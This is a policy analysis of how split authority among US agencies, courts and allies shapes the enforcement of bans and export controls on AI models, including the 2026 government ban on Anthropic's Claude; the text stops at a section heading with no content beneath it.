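# How divided government authority affects the enforcement of restrictions on AI models

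## What a restriction on an AI model is, and who can impose one

In April 2026 the news site Axios reported in *Scoop* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, then the most powerful model from the American AI company Anthropic. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, is part of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War in official papers since September 2025. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems.

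A model-level restriction is a government rule that forbids or limits the use of, or access to, a named AI model, a family of models or one developer's models. Laws that put the same duties on every developer and limits on selling computer chips do not count, though both may affect the same companies. Authority over a restriction is fragmented when several bodies can each make or block decisions about it. Leakage is use or transfer that happens despite a restriction meant to stop it. Whether fragmented authority causes leakage is harder to establish than the NSA story suggests, partly because "ban" can refer to several quite different legal acts.

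### The US bodies involved

Many of the documented cases come from the United States, which has no single regulator for AI models.

| Body | Its part in restricting models |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Buys AI for the armed forces and can exclude suppliers from military systems. The NSA sits inside it and is also an intelligence agency. |
| Department of Commerce | Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. |
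| General Services Administration (GSA) | Runs the catalogues and shared services through which agencies buy. |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | A White House office that tells agencies how to buy and use technology. |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Part of Homeland Security. Gives civilian agencies binding orders on computer security. |
| Federal courts | Can suspend or annul what any of the others has done. |

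Technical knowledge of AI models and legal power over them belong to different agencies. CAISI evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, but it does so under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). GSA has no comparable testing role, yet it can make a model hard for federal agencies to buy overnight. In February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA announced the same evening that it was dropping the company from its AI platform and its main purchasing schedule, according to the law firm Venable in *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*.

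### Four forms of restriction

The simplest restriction bans an AI model from official devices and networks. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, archived in AGORA, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered" AI from Pentagon systems and devices. Congress defined covered AI by its developer, as anything made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, by the Chinese company High Flyer, or by an entity that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20 percent of. The ban therefore covers DeepSeek's chatbot app and also its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. It is less clear whether the ban covers another company's model built on DeepSeek's parameters, because the definition doesn't mention derivatives.

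In section 1532, Congress told the Secretary to consider excluding AI from companies that are based in countries such as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, or that are on certain US government lists, where the Secretary finds a risk to national security. The section does not require the Secretary to exclude this AI, although Legis1, a site that follows legislation, described it as a prohibition on AI from those four countries.

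The second form, exclusion from contracts, binds private companies as well as officials, but how much of a company's business it covers varies widely. Under section 1532, a contractor may not use DeepSeek's or High Flyer's AI in performing a Pentagon contract but may use it elsewhere. The 2018 ban on equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei was much broader and, as Venable pointed out, covered contractors' use of the equipment even in work unrelated to the government.

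A supply-chain risk designation is narrower than either. It applies to a supplier, not a model, and the main statute is section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. Only the Secretary of Defense and the Secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use it, and only against the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. The official must consult procurement staff, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and notify Congress. The supplier is then excluded from contracts and subcontracts for those systems. The US District Court for the Northern District of California observed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that nothing in section 3252 lets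 the Secretary shut a company out of other agencies or order all defence contractors to stop dealing with it.

The third form is the export licence requirement. Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Commerce can impose this requirement on a single firm by an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a named item. On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Mayer Brown thought this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights (the trained parameters) or source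 code, as the controlled item. Enforcing a control on weights means watching for the copying of files. Commerce's letter also treated a foreigner's remote access to a model running on American servers as an export, so an enforcer would have to watch that too. The letter bound Anthropic alone, so it affected users only through what Anthropic did. Commerce lifted the requirement after 18 days.

Finally, a limit on release holds a model back or confines it to chosen customers. In the United States, such limits are formally voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order names no models, and the director of the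 NSA decides which ones are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The President added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Commerce's letter to Anthropic followed ten days later, on a separate legal basis. Developers may still limit a release at the government's request, and Mayer Brown noted that another developer did so later that month, restricting its new models to a small group of partners. Anthropic's earlier decision to confine Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations was the company's own, so it was not a model-level restriction, though it would have looked much the same to a customer who was turned away.

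### From order to penalty

An order restricting an AI model has little effect until someone finds out where the model is in use, because an agency without an inventory cannot know what to remove. Compiling one is difficult because models are often built into other products. The District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that defence contractors supply the government with products that contain Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, or that were made with its help.

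Removal usually has a deadline, and deadlines move. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months from 27 February 2026. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then set 180 days in a memo of early March. Breaking Defense (2026), a trade publication, obtained a second memo, dated 2 April and almost word for word the same, that restarted the 180 days. The end date went from 27 August to 2 September to 29 September. (The later memo also dropped the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk.)

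For monitoring, the Pentagon has an official website for reporting compliance, which suggests that its units report on themselves. Homeland Security used firewall blocks, which are a stronger method but stop only traffic on the department's own network.

A waiver is an official exemption from a restriction. Davies kept the power to grant waivers for herself, CBS News reported. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that the activity had to be mission-critical and have no viable alternative, and that the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Congress was more permissive with DeepSeek, allowing the Secretary to waive section 1532 for scientific research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for counter-terrorism and other military operations, or for mission-critical functions.

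Penalties are the step most often missing. Congress put no penalty in section 1532, so a contractor who breaks it faces whatever the contract and general procurement law provide. The section also doesn't require an inventory or progress reports. Export law, by contrast, provides fines and prison terms for wilful violations.

Use that continues after an order is a breach only if the rule covers that user, the deadline has passed and nobody has granted a waiver. Use during a phase-out is lawful. Use by a body the rule does not cover is also lawful, and reflects a difference between authorities rather than a failure of enforcement. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that Justice Department lawyers conceded in court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other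 customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. A survey that asked defence contractors whether they still used Claude would include all of this use, which readers could easily mistake for defiance.

Court orders also change which restrictions are in force. On 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin suspended the President's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. Her order left the Pentagon free to drop Anthropic by any lawful means, but an agency that kept using Claude after the order took effect was not breaching the suspended measures (Lin, 2026). The NSA's use of Mythos, reported in April, therefore cannot be classed as a breach without knowing which rule bound the agency at the time and whether it had an exemption.

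### Where authority divides

The NSA case is a division between a department and one of its parts. Agencies can also pursue conflicting policies while obeying the same president. In the June executive order, the President told CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get covered frontier models where appropriate. Ten days later, Commerce restricted two of the most capable ones. That same week, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies pressing for the new tools while the White House had not said whether they could have them.

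One office can hold separate powers under different statutes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, once under section 3252 and once under a title 41 provision (U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*) that the head of any executive agency can use. The intelligence agencies and the Secretary of Energy have parallel powers. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges to title 41 designations go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The section 3252 designation went before a trial court in California, which held it unlawful on 27 August 2026. Within a month the appeals court upheld the title 41 designation, as the Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

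The federal government and the states disagree over who may make rules for AI models. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and the Justice Department joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Most of these laws impose general duties, so they fall outside the definition of a model-level restriction, but a state can also ban a model from its own devices, whatever federal agencies do.

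Allied governments further divide authority over AI models, and no American body can remove that division. Axios reported that while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a risk, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute. But in June, a US order required Anthropic to cut off access for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted by Bloomberg Law in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The quoted wording contains no exception for allied governments.

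Dividing authority among government bodies can weaken or strengthen a restriction. Under an any-may-permit rule, one body's approval is enough to allow use, so a user can look for the most lenient official. Under an all-must-permit rule, every body involved has to approve, so the strictest official decides. The first rule applied when a civilian agency could buy Claude while the Pentagon would not. Anthropic faced the second when it had to defeat both designations to sell to national security systems again, and it defeated only one. In formal models of divided authority, the outcome depends on which rule applies.

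The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has standard terms for some kinds of divided authority. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) defines fragmentation as several agencies, or several parts of one agency, working on the same broad national need when the service could be delivered better. Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means that they do the same thing for the same beneficiaries. By these definitions, BIS and the Pentagon are at most a case of fragmentation, since they both act on the security risks of Anthropic's models but by different means. Congress also ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, separately but in the same act, to remove DeepSeek. Those orders come closer to overlap, and to duplication in the case of the NSA, which answers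 to both.

GAO counts an area as fragmented only if somebody could improve it, so anyone who used that definition to ask whether fragmentation does harm would partly assume the answer. GAO itself allowed that having several agencies in one area may be appropriate or beneficial. Its terms also come from the study of services, where the worry is waste. They describe who works on what but not who can overrule whom, which matters more for a prohibition.

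### Other explanations for a leak

Suppose that a restriction leaks and that authority over it is divided. The division may still be innocent.

Having too few enforcers would produce the same result under a single authority. One official with sole power over waivers for the whole Pentagon may still be a bottleneck, even though that authority is undivided. If staffing is the cause, leakage should fall when an agency hires inspectors and stay the same when the government merges two agencies without adding any.

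Some uses of AI models are hidden from everyone but the user. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model is on Pentagon systems the company cannot alter it or shut it down, as the District Court for the Northern District of California found. The supplier therefore cannot help police the customer's use. With an open-weight model, the user may run a copy on their own machine with no supplier involved. Even a government with undivided authority would miss these uses.

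An order can also fail because it is unlawful or badly drafted. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but government lawyers later defended a much narrower restriction. Officials and firms who ignored the announcement and followed the statute were right to do so. Because courts are among the bodies that divide authority, these causes are hard to separate in a table of lapsed restrictions, which doesn't show whether a judge annulled a bad order or obstructed a good one.

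Real disagreement about the risk is the explanation hardest to separate from fragmentation. Some defence officials told Axios that Anthropic's conduct in contract talks proved that the military could not rely on it. Others in the administration wanted the dispute over so that they could use the tools. The second group had grounds for its view. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a Pentagon under secretary wrote to the company's chief executive that "we are very close here". If officials differ that much over whether a model is dangerous, putting them all in one department moves the argument inside that department. This may produce one answer, but not necessarily the strict one.

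## What theory predicts when several bodies share a decision

When officials disagree about an AI model, the rules for combining their decisions determine whether the strict or the lenient view wins. Political scientists, lawyers and economists have studied such rules for decades, mostly in banking, food safety and legislative oversight of agencies. Divided authority is normal in American government. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* cites a count by Farhang and Yaver (2016) in which the average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies. Some federal rules work under these conditions, so dividing authority probably does not always ruin enforcement.

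### One approval or all of them

Suppose n offices independently decide whether to approve a request to use a restricted model, and each approves with probability p. If approval from any one office is enough, the request fails only if every office refuses, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If every office must approve, it succeeds with probability pⁿ.

If five offices can each waive a ban, and each independently grants only one request in ten, a user who applies to all five gets a waiver with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If a user instead needs approval from four offices, and each independently approves nine requests in ten, the user succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Adding a sixth waiver office would loosen the ban, while adding a fifth approver would tighten it. Because waived uses are lawful, extra waiver offices may even reduce the number of violations.

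The same reasoning applies to imposing a restriction. Dividing authority makes a ban less likely if several bodies must agree to it, and more likely if any one of them can impose it alone. US export licences, on which several departments have a say, fall somewhere between the two permission rules.

The figure of 0.41 assumes that the user applies to all five offices and that their decisions differ only by chance. Offices usually also differ in policy. Suppose that four of the five approve 2 percent of requests and the fifth approves 42 percent, which leaves the average at 10 percent. A user who knows this can apply only to the fifth office and have a 42 percent chance of approval, slightly better than the chance from applying to five identical offices.

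Banks have been able to choose among regulators. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argued that Congress overlooked a possible remedy, which was to create more overlap so that a bank could not choose exclusive regulation by the weakest regulator. In their account, exclusivity caused the harm because choosing a lenient regulator shut the others out. A bank would have gained less from choosing a lenient regulator if a second one also had power over it.

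Forum shopping also matters less when no one has to apply for a permit. Li (2019) suggested that competition between agencies may have different effects in law enforcement than in granting permits. One likely reason is that a lenient agency's approval can bind the government, whereas a lenient investigator does not stop a stricter one from bringing a case.

A rule that requires every body to give permission has its own drawbacks. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) distinguishes four ways in which Congress divides authority among agencies: giving them the same function, giving them closely related functions, giving them different missions that oblige them to cooperate, and requiring them all to concur. Freeman and Rossi thought that concurrence created the most acute problems, because each agency can block the rest. Their example was a power line across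 federal land, which may need approval from many regulators and land managers. Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits in 2005, and nine agencies signed an agreement the next year. It had little effect, and applicants still had to apply to one agency after another until the agencies negotiated a new agreement in 2009. The old process was restrictive because it caused delays, which were unrelated to how risky a particular line was.

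Vetoes also change who can influence the outcome. Freeman and Rossi accepted the usual argument that lobbying several agencies costs more than lobbying one, but noted that where each agency has a veto, capturing one could disable the whole scheme. A company that wants the government to use its model would have to persuade every approver, while a competitor that wants to keep it out would have to persuade only one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Optimal Regulatory Design, Fragmentation, and Abolition*, which discusses a model by Klick, Parisi and Schulz, points out that when agencies review a merger in sequence, one agency's approval lets the next extract more from the parties. A model developer that needs several approvals could likewise face a new condition from each agency.

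### Twenty-four agencies and the weakest link

A government-wide ban differs from a request for permission because each agency has to remove the model from its own systems. If 24 agencies each independently comply with probability 0.95, the probability that they all comply is 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. For that probability to reach 0.95, each agency would have to comply with probability of about 0.998.

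Yet the expected number of agencies that fail to comply is only 24 × 0.05, or 1.2. If the agencies are of similar size, about 95 percent of the use has stopped. Whether the ban has mostly succeeded depends on the harm it was meant to prevent.

Some harms occur in full after a single leak. If a ban is meant to keep a model's weights from an adversary, one copied file defeats it, because the adversary can make more copies. For such harms the relevant figure is 0.71, the probability that at least one agency fails. Other harms grow with total use, such as money paid to an excluded supplier or routine data that staff type into a foreign company's chatbot. For these, 5 percent of the use does roughly 5 percent of the harm, and perfect compliance may not be worth pursuing. One ban can aim to prevent both kinds of harm. A few routine prompts from a non-compliant office may reveal very little, but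 a single prompt containing a military secret may reveal everything the ban was meant to protect.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the "weakest link" its standard formula in 1983. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) corrected one of the original diagrams and restated the formula as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is the protection everyone gets. In the usual theory of public goods, X is the sum of the contributions. In Hirshleifer's "best-shot" case, X is the largest single contribution, as when a group needs only one member to succeed.

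Hirshleifer found that groups underprovide less under the weakest-link formula than when contributions add up, and more under the best-shot formula. When contributions add up, a member can rely on what the others give. Under the weakest-link formula, nobody gets more protection than they provide, so a member who wants to be safe has a reason to match the rest. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions with players who contributed in sequence. The results strongly confirmed the predicted order, with the least free riding under the weakest-link formula.

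That favorable result depends on every member wanting the protection. An agency that thinks a banned model is harmless, or that expects the damage to fall on another department, gains nothing by matching the others. Most real cases are also less extreme than the formula. Cornes (2007) treated the weakest link as the extreme of a family of "weaker-link" cases, in which the lowest contributions count for more than the others but do not decide the result alone. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) showed that self-enforcing arrangements can leave groups of countries facing weaker-link problems better off than separate action. However, its analysis starts from identical countries, and allies restricting an AI model may differ greatly. One may have its own developers to protect, while another may depend entirely on American suppliers.

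### When the decisions are not independent

The least realistic assumption in these calculations is that agencies decide independently, since they read the same memo, ask the same lawyers and buy from the same contractors. The table keeps each agency's own probability fixed and changes only the correlation between their decisions.

| Case | Independent | All decide alike | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
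| All 24 agencies comply (0.95 each) | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0 to 0.95 |
| At least one of five offices grants a waiver (0.1 each) | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| All four offices approve (0.9 each) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.90 |

The other end of each range comes from decisions that never coincide. For instance, if five offices each have a 0.1 chance of granting a request, and no two ever grant the same one, the chance that at least one grants it is 0.50.

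When a shared cause influences the agencies' decisions, the chance that all of them comply falls between its values for independent and identical decisions. Suppose that half of all orders are clear, with each agency complying with probability 0.99, and half are vague, with each complying with probability 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all 24 comply rises from 0.29 to about 0.44. The expected number of failures stays at 1.2 however the decisions are linked, but linked failures tend to happen together. If all agencies behave alike, there is a 5 percent chance that all 24 fail at once, which is practically impossible if they act independently. Linked decisions therefore reduce the risk from harms that need only one leak. For harms that grow with use, they leave the average unchanged but make a very bad outcome more likely.

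This also suggests that the five waiver offices could limit shopping without merging. If they could see one another's refusals and always followed the first decision, a user's chance of getting a waiver would fall from 0.41 to 0.10, but a mistaken first refusal would also stand.

### One agency with several superiors

Political scientists call a body that gives orders a principal and the body that carries them out an agent. When two principals disagree, their agent cannot obey both, but it can often choose between them, and the one it obeys may protect it from the other. This could happen at the NSA, which has two sets of superiors. Such conflicts are a familiar explanation for why agencies drift from what legislators wanted.

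Principals who agree can also lose control of an agency. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, modelled two legislative overseers who both value an agency's project. Only the agency knows how efficient it is. Each overseer can pay for an audit that may reveal this, and both learn what either audit finds.

Suppose two overseers can each order an audit that costs C and succeeds with probability π. Each gains G from learning the truth, whoever ordered the audit, and we ignore any private credit for exposing waste. The first audit is then worth πG to each overseer. When C lies between πG and 2πG, an audit is worth its cost to the two together, but neither has a reason to order it alone. With π = 0.5, G = 10 and C = 6, an audit is worth 5 to each overseer, so neither orders one. A second audit would add only π(1 − π)G = 2.5 to each, because it helps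 only when the first fails.

Gailmard also allowed for private rewards to overseers, such as press coverage for a crusade against waste. In the example, a private reward worth more than 1 would be enough to produce an audit. Under a ban on an AI model, the hidden fact is how much use remains, and the theory suggests that overseers will pursue a scandal about one famous model and neglect dull inventory checks. But Gailmard's theory is about project costs, and an agency's wish to keep a useful tool may not affect its behavior the way its wish to avoid effort does.

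### Redundancy as insurance

Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) makes the classic case for overlap. It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that planes are reliable because they contain more than they strictly need. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" would have no way to detect its own errors.

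The argument is strongest for the detection stage of enforcement. If two inspectors each find 70 percent of breaches, and their misses are unrelated, together they find 91 percent. If both work from the same incomplete inventory, the second inspector does not help find the systems it omits. Freeman and Rossi gave the example of offshore drilling, where a Coast Guard inspection could reveal a safety failure that the main regulator had let pass.

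*Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), which restates the argument of Gersen's 2007 article on overlapping and "underlapping" jurisdiction, agrees that duplication reduces the chance of failure, particularly when effort and errors are not correlated. It adds that Congress can use overlap to motivate agencies, by rewarding the one that performs with money, staff or more jurisdiction, and that officials, unlike engine parts, react to the presence of a second agency. Gersen classified jurisdiction by whether one agency or several hold the power and whether they cover the whole field. Jurisdictions can overlap, so that two agencies may act, or underlap, so that neither may. A contractor's copy of a banned model, running outside any government network, could fall into an underlap, and adding inspectors where jurisdictions overlap would not find it.

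Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models officials' reactions as a formal game. A political principal chooses how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies, which have their own preferences, choose their policies or how hard to work. Several agencies can do worse than one because each relies on the others. In an invented example, a single agency finds 90 percent of breaches. The government adds a second agency, and both reduce their effort until each finds 60 percent. If their chances of finding a breach are independent, together they find 84 percent. Two agencies would beat the original one only if each still found more than about 68 percent.

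Ting's results depend on what the agencies want. Redundancy can help a principal whose aims differ from the agencies', but it helps less if even one agency's aims are already close to the principal's. It can be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from an agency that performs poorly. So a second enforcer should add most where the existing one cares little about the ban. Where an existing agency already wants the ban to work, a second may mainly lead it to make less effort. Jason Marisam, a legal scholar cited by Freeman and Rossi, went further and argued that abdication is the most common result when Congress gives two agencies the same job.

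### Coordination without merger

Freeman and Rossi thought that coordination would usually work better than merging agencies. They described four sets of tools: consultation between agencies, written agreements, joint rules and management by the White House. Agreements are quick and flexible, but courts generally cannot enforce them, and an agency can block one by refusing to cooperate. Joint rules last longer and can be challenged in court. Agreements work best where conflict is low. Where it is high, Freeman and Rossi expected agencies to need outside pressure and perhaps central supervision. That is a problem for restrictions on AI models, because the hard cases are the ones where officials disagree about the danger.

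A body that must only be consulted can have more power than its formal role suggests. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency must consult wildlife officials about major projects but formally makes the decision itself. Ignoring their advice can expose the agency to penalties and defeat in court, so the advice often works as a veto. In practice, this is close to an all-must-permit rule.

Mergers have a mixed record in the same article. Congress put what had been more than forty agencies' work into the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001, but disputes over jurisdiction in drug enforcement persisted. Merging 24 agencies that each comply with probability 0.95 raises the chance of full compliance from 0.29 to 0.95 only if the merged body acts as one. If its 24 divisions still act independently, the chance stays at 0.29. Gersen added a reason to doubt central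 control. The official at the top depends on information from the units below, which have reason to slant it towards the outcome they want. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warned that coordination by statute can blur executive agencies' accountability to the President.

### Telling the theories apart

All of these mechanisms are consistent with a restriction leaking under divided authority, so counting leaks cannot distinguish between them. They differ in where leaks should appear and what should stop them.

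| Mechanism | What records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping for leniency | Requests cluster at one office and move when it tightens; refused users reapply elsewhere | Users apply to their usual office whatever its approval rate |
| Conflicting orders | Use persists in agencies whose superiors disagree, and ends when they agree, with no new staff | Agencies with one superior lag just as much |
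| Overseers relying on one another | Fewer audits where more bodies could order them, even if all support the ban | Audits follow budgets and nothing else |
| Weakest link | Leaks concentrate in agencies with the least capacity or interest | Leaks follow the size of agencies |
| Redundancy as insurance | A second inspector finds breaches the first missed, especially with different data | Both find the same breaches |
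| Enforcers relying on one another | Each agency inspects less after another joins, above all if both support the ban | Inspections per agency hold steady |
| Vetoes | Approvals fall and waits lengthen with each added approver | Approval rates and waits stay flat |

Several of these patterns are hard to tell apart without close study. Checking could drop because overseers leave audits to one another or because enforcers leave inspections to one another, so an investigator would need to know which group had stopped doing its checks. The clearest evidence would come from a case in which a government added or removed one body without changing the rule, the staff or the banned model, but governments seldom reorganise this way.

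The probabilities in this arithmetic are round numbers chosen for clarity, and no formula can supply the real ones. Estimating an office's waiver rate, for example, requires records of both refusals and approvals. A formula also can't show that the rate would stay the same under a different structure. An official who becomes the only person able to grant waivers may become stricter for fear of blame, or more lenient because every urgent mission now depends on that official's approval. The permission formulas also leave out people who never ask, and a slow process with many approvers may discourage more people from asking.

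An even harder problem is that the reasons for dividing authority may themselves affect enforcement. Freeman and Rossi described a bargaining model in which the House, the Senate and the President each want a different policy. Giving the task to either of two existing agencies alone would produce a result they could not all accept, so they give it to both. If Congress tends to divide authority where it is itself divided, contested restrictions will have more bodies in charge of them and also more officials who do not want to enforce them. More violations would then get past these restrictions than others, even if the number of bodies had no effect.

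## The US government's ban on Claude in 2026

Governments seldom reveal how their agencies carry out a ban, but Anthropic's lawsuit over the ban on Claude forced the US government to file internal alerts and emails in court. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California drew on them in a 59-page order of 27 August 2026. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the second of the two designations on 25 September (No. 26-1049). Both courts had to decide whether the ban was lawful and only briefly considered whether agencies obeyed it, so the evidence on compliance is detailed in some places and missing in others.

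### From a contract clause to a government-wide order

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users, which were looser than its terms for the public, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

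In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. After that, any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to that policy.

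Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also thought that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

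The Pentagon answered that elected and appointed officials, not a vendor, decide how the armed forces use their tools. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, had a more practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation might reasonably refuse to depend on that call.

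Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic filed in court said the company had raised concerns with the contractor, Palantir, about the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

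At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Lin later counted it against the government that the two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them.

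President Trump posted the next day at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline. He told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order directing his department to designate Anthropic and telling military contractors to stop doing business with it.

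The Pentagon prepared its reasons after the posts. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, one business day later. He wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and that the company had grown hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. The 180-day removal memo followed on 5 March and also required Pentagon units to write the ban into current and future contracts. That same day, Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

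### What the agencies did

Most civilian agencies acted before the Pentagon had finished its paperwork. The table follows Lin's order, which covers the 18 bodies that Anthropic sued.

| Body | Response in February and March 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Ordered removal from all systems within 180 days | Terminated |
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service, 27 February | Blocked |
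| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude with immediate effect | Blocked |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Director announced an end to all use | Terminated |
| State | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and drop it as a subcontractor | Terminated |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model, 28 February, then announced a general ban | Blocked |
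| Treasury | Announced an end to all use, 2 March; models gone by the end of the week | Terminated |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all staff | Blocked |
| Energy | Its nuclear security arm paused work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | Terminated |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until it received further guidance, 3 March | Suspended |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude; told staff to look for alternatives | Interim action |
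| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to make Claude inaccessible to everyone | Interim action |
| Commerce | Several offices removed Anthropic's products | Interim action |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Interim action |
| Social Security Administration, Federal Reserve Board, National Endowment for the Arts, Executive Office of the President | No evidence of any step | No action |

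Lin sorted the agencies by whether each had reached a final decision that Anthropic could challenge, not by how thoroughly each had removed Claude. Lin treated the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision as interim, although its staff had orders to remove Claude completely, and Homeland Security's as final because of its firewall order.

Fourteen of the 18 bodies had acted by early March, and most of those that took firm action did so within hours. Although they had separate heads, budgets and contracts, their decisions were strongly correlated because they were all following the same post, so fragmentation did not slow this order down.

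The four inactive bodies may have had nothing to remove. For most of the others, the record contains only an announcement or an instruction to staff, and the Treasury entry is one of the few that record a result. Nobody in the lawsuit had reason to investigate further. Government lawyers argued that the record did not establish that every agency had complied at once, and that Anthropic had therefore not suffered the loss it claimed. Lin replied that the instructions given to the agencies were what mattered.

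Private companies went further than the law required. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and defence contractors began to review or end their reliance on it. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, with no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. Some companies were complying with Hegseth's ban on any "commercial activity", which the government later conceded had no statutory basis. At least part of the enforcement failure was therefore that firms stopped doing things no valid rule forbade, whereas studies of enforcement usually count use that continues against the rules.

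### Two statutes, two results

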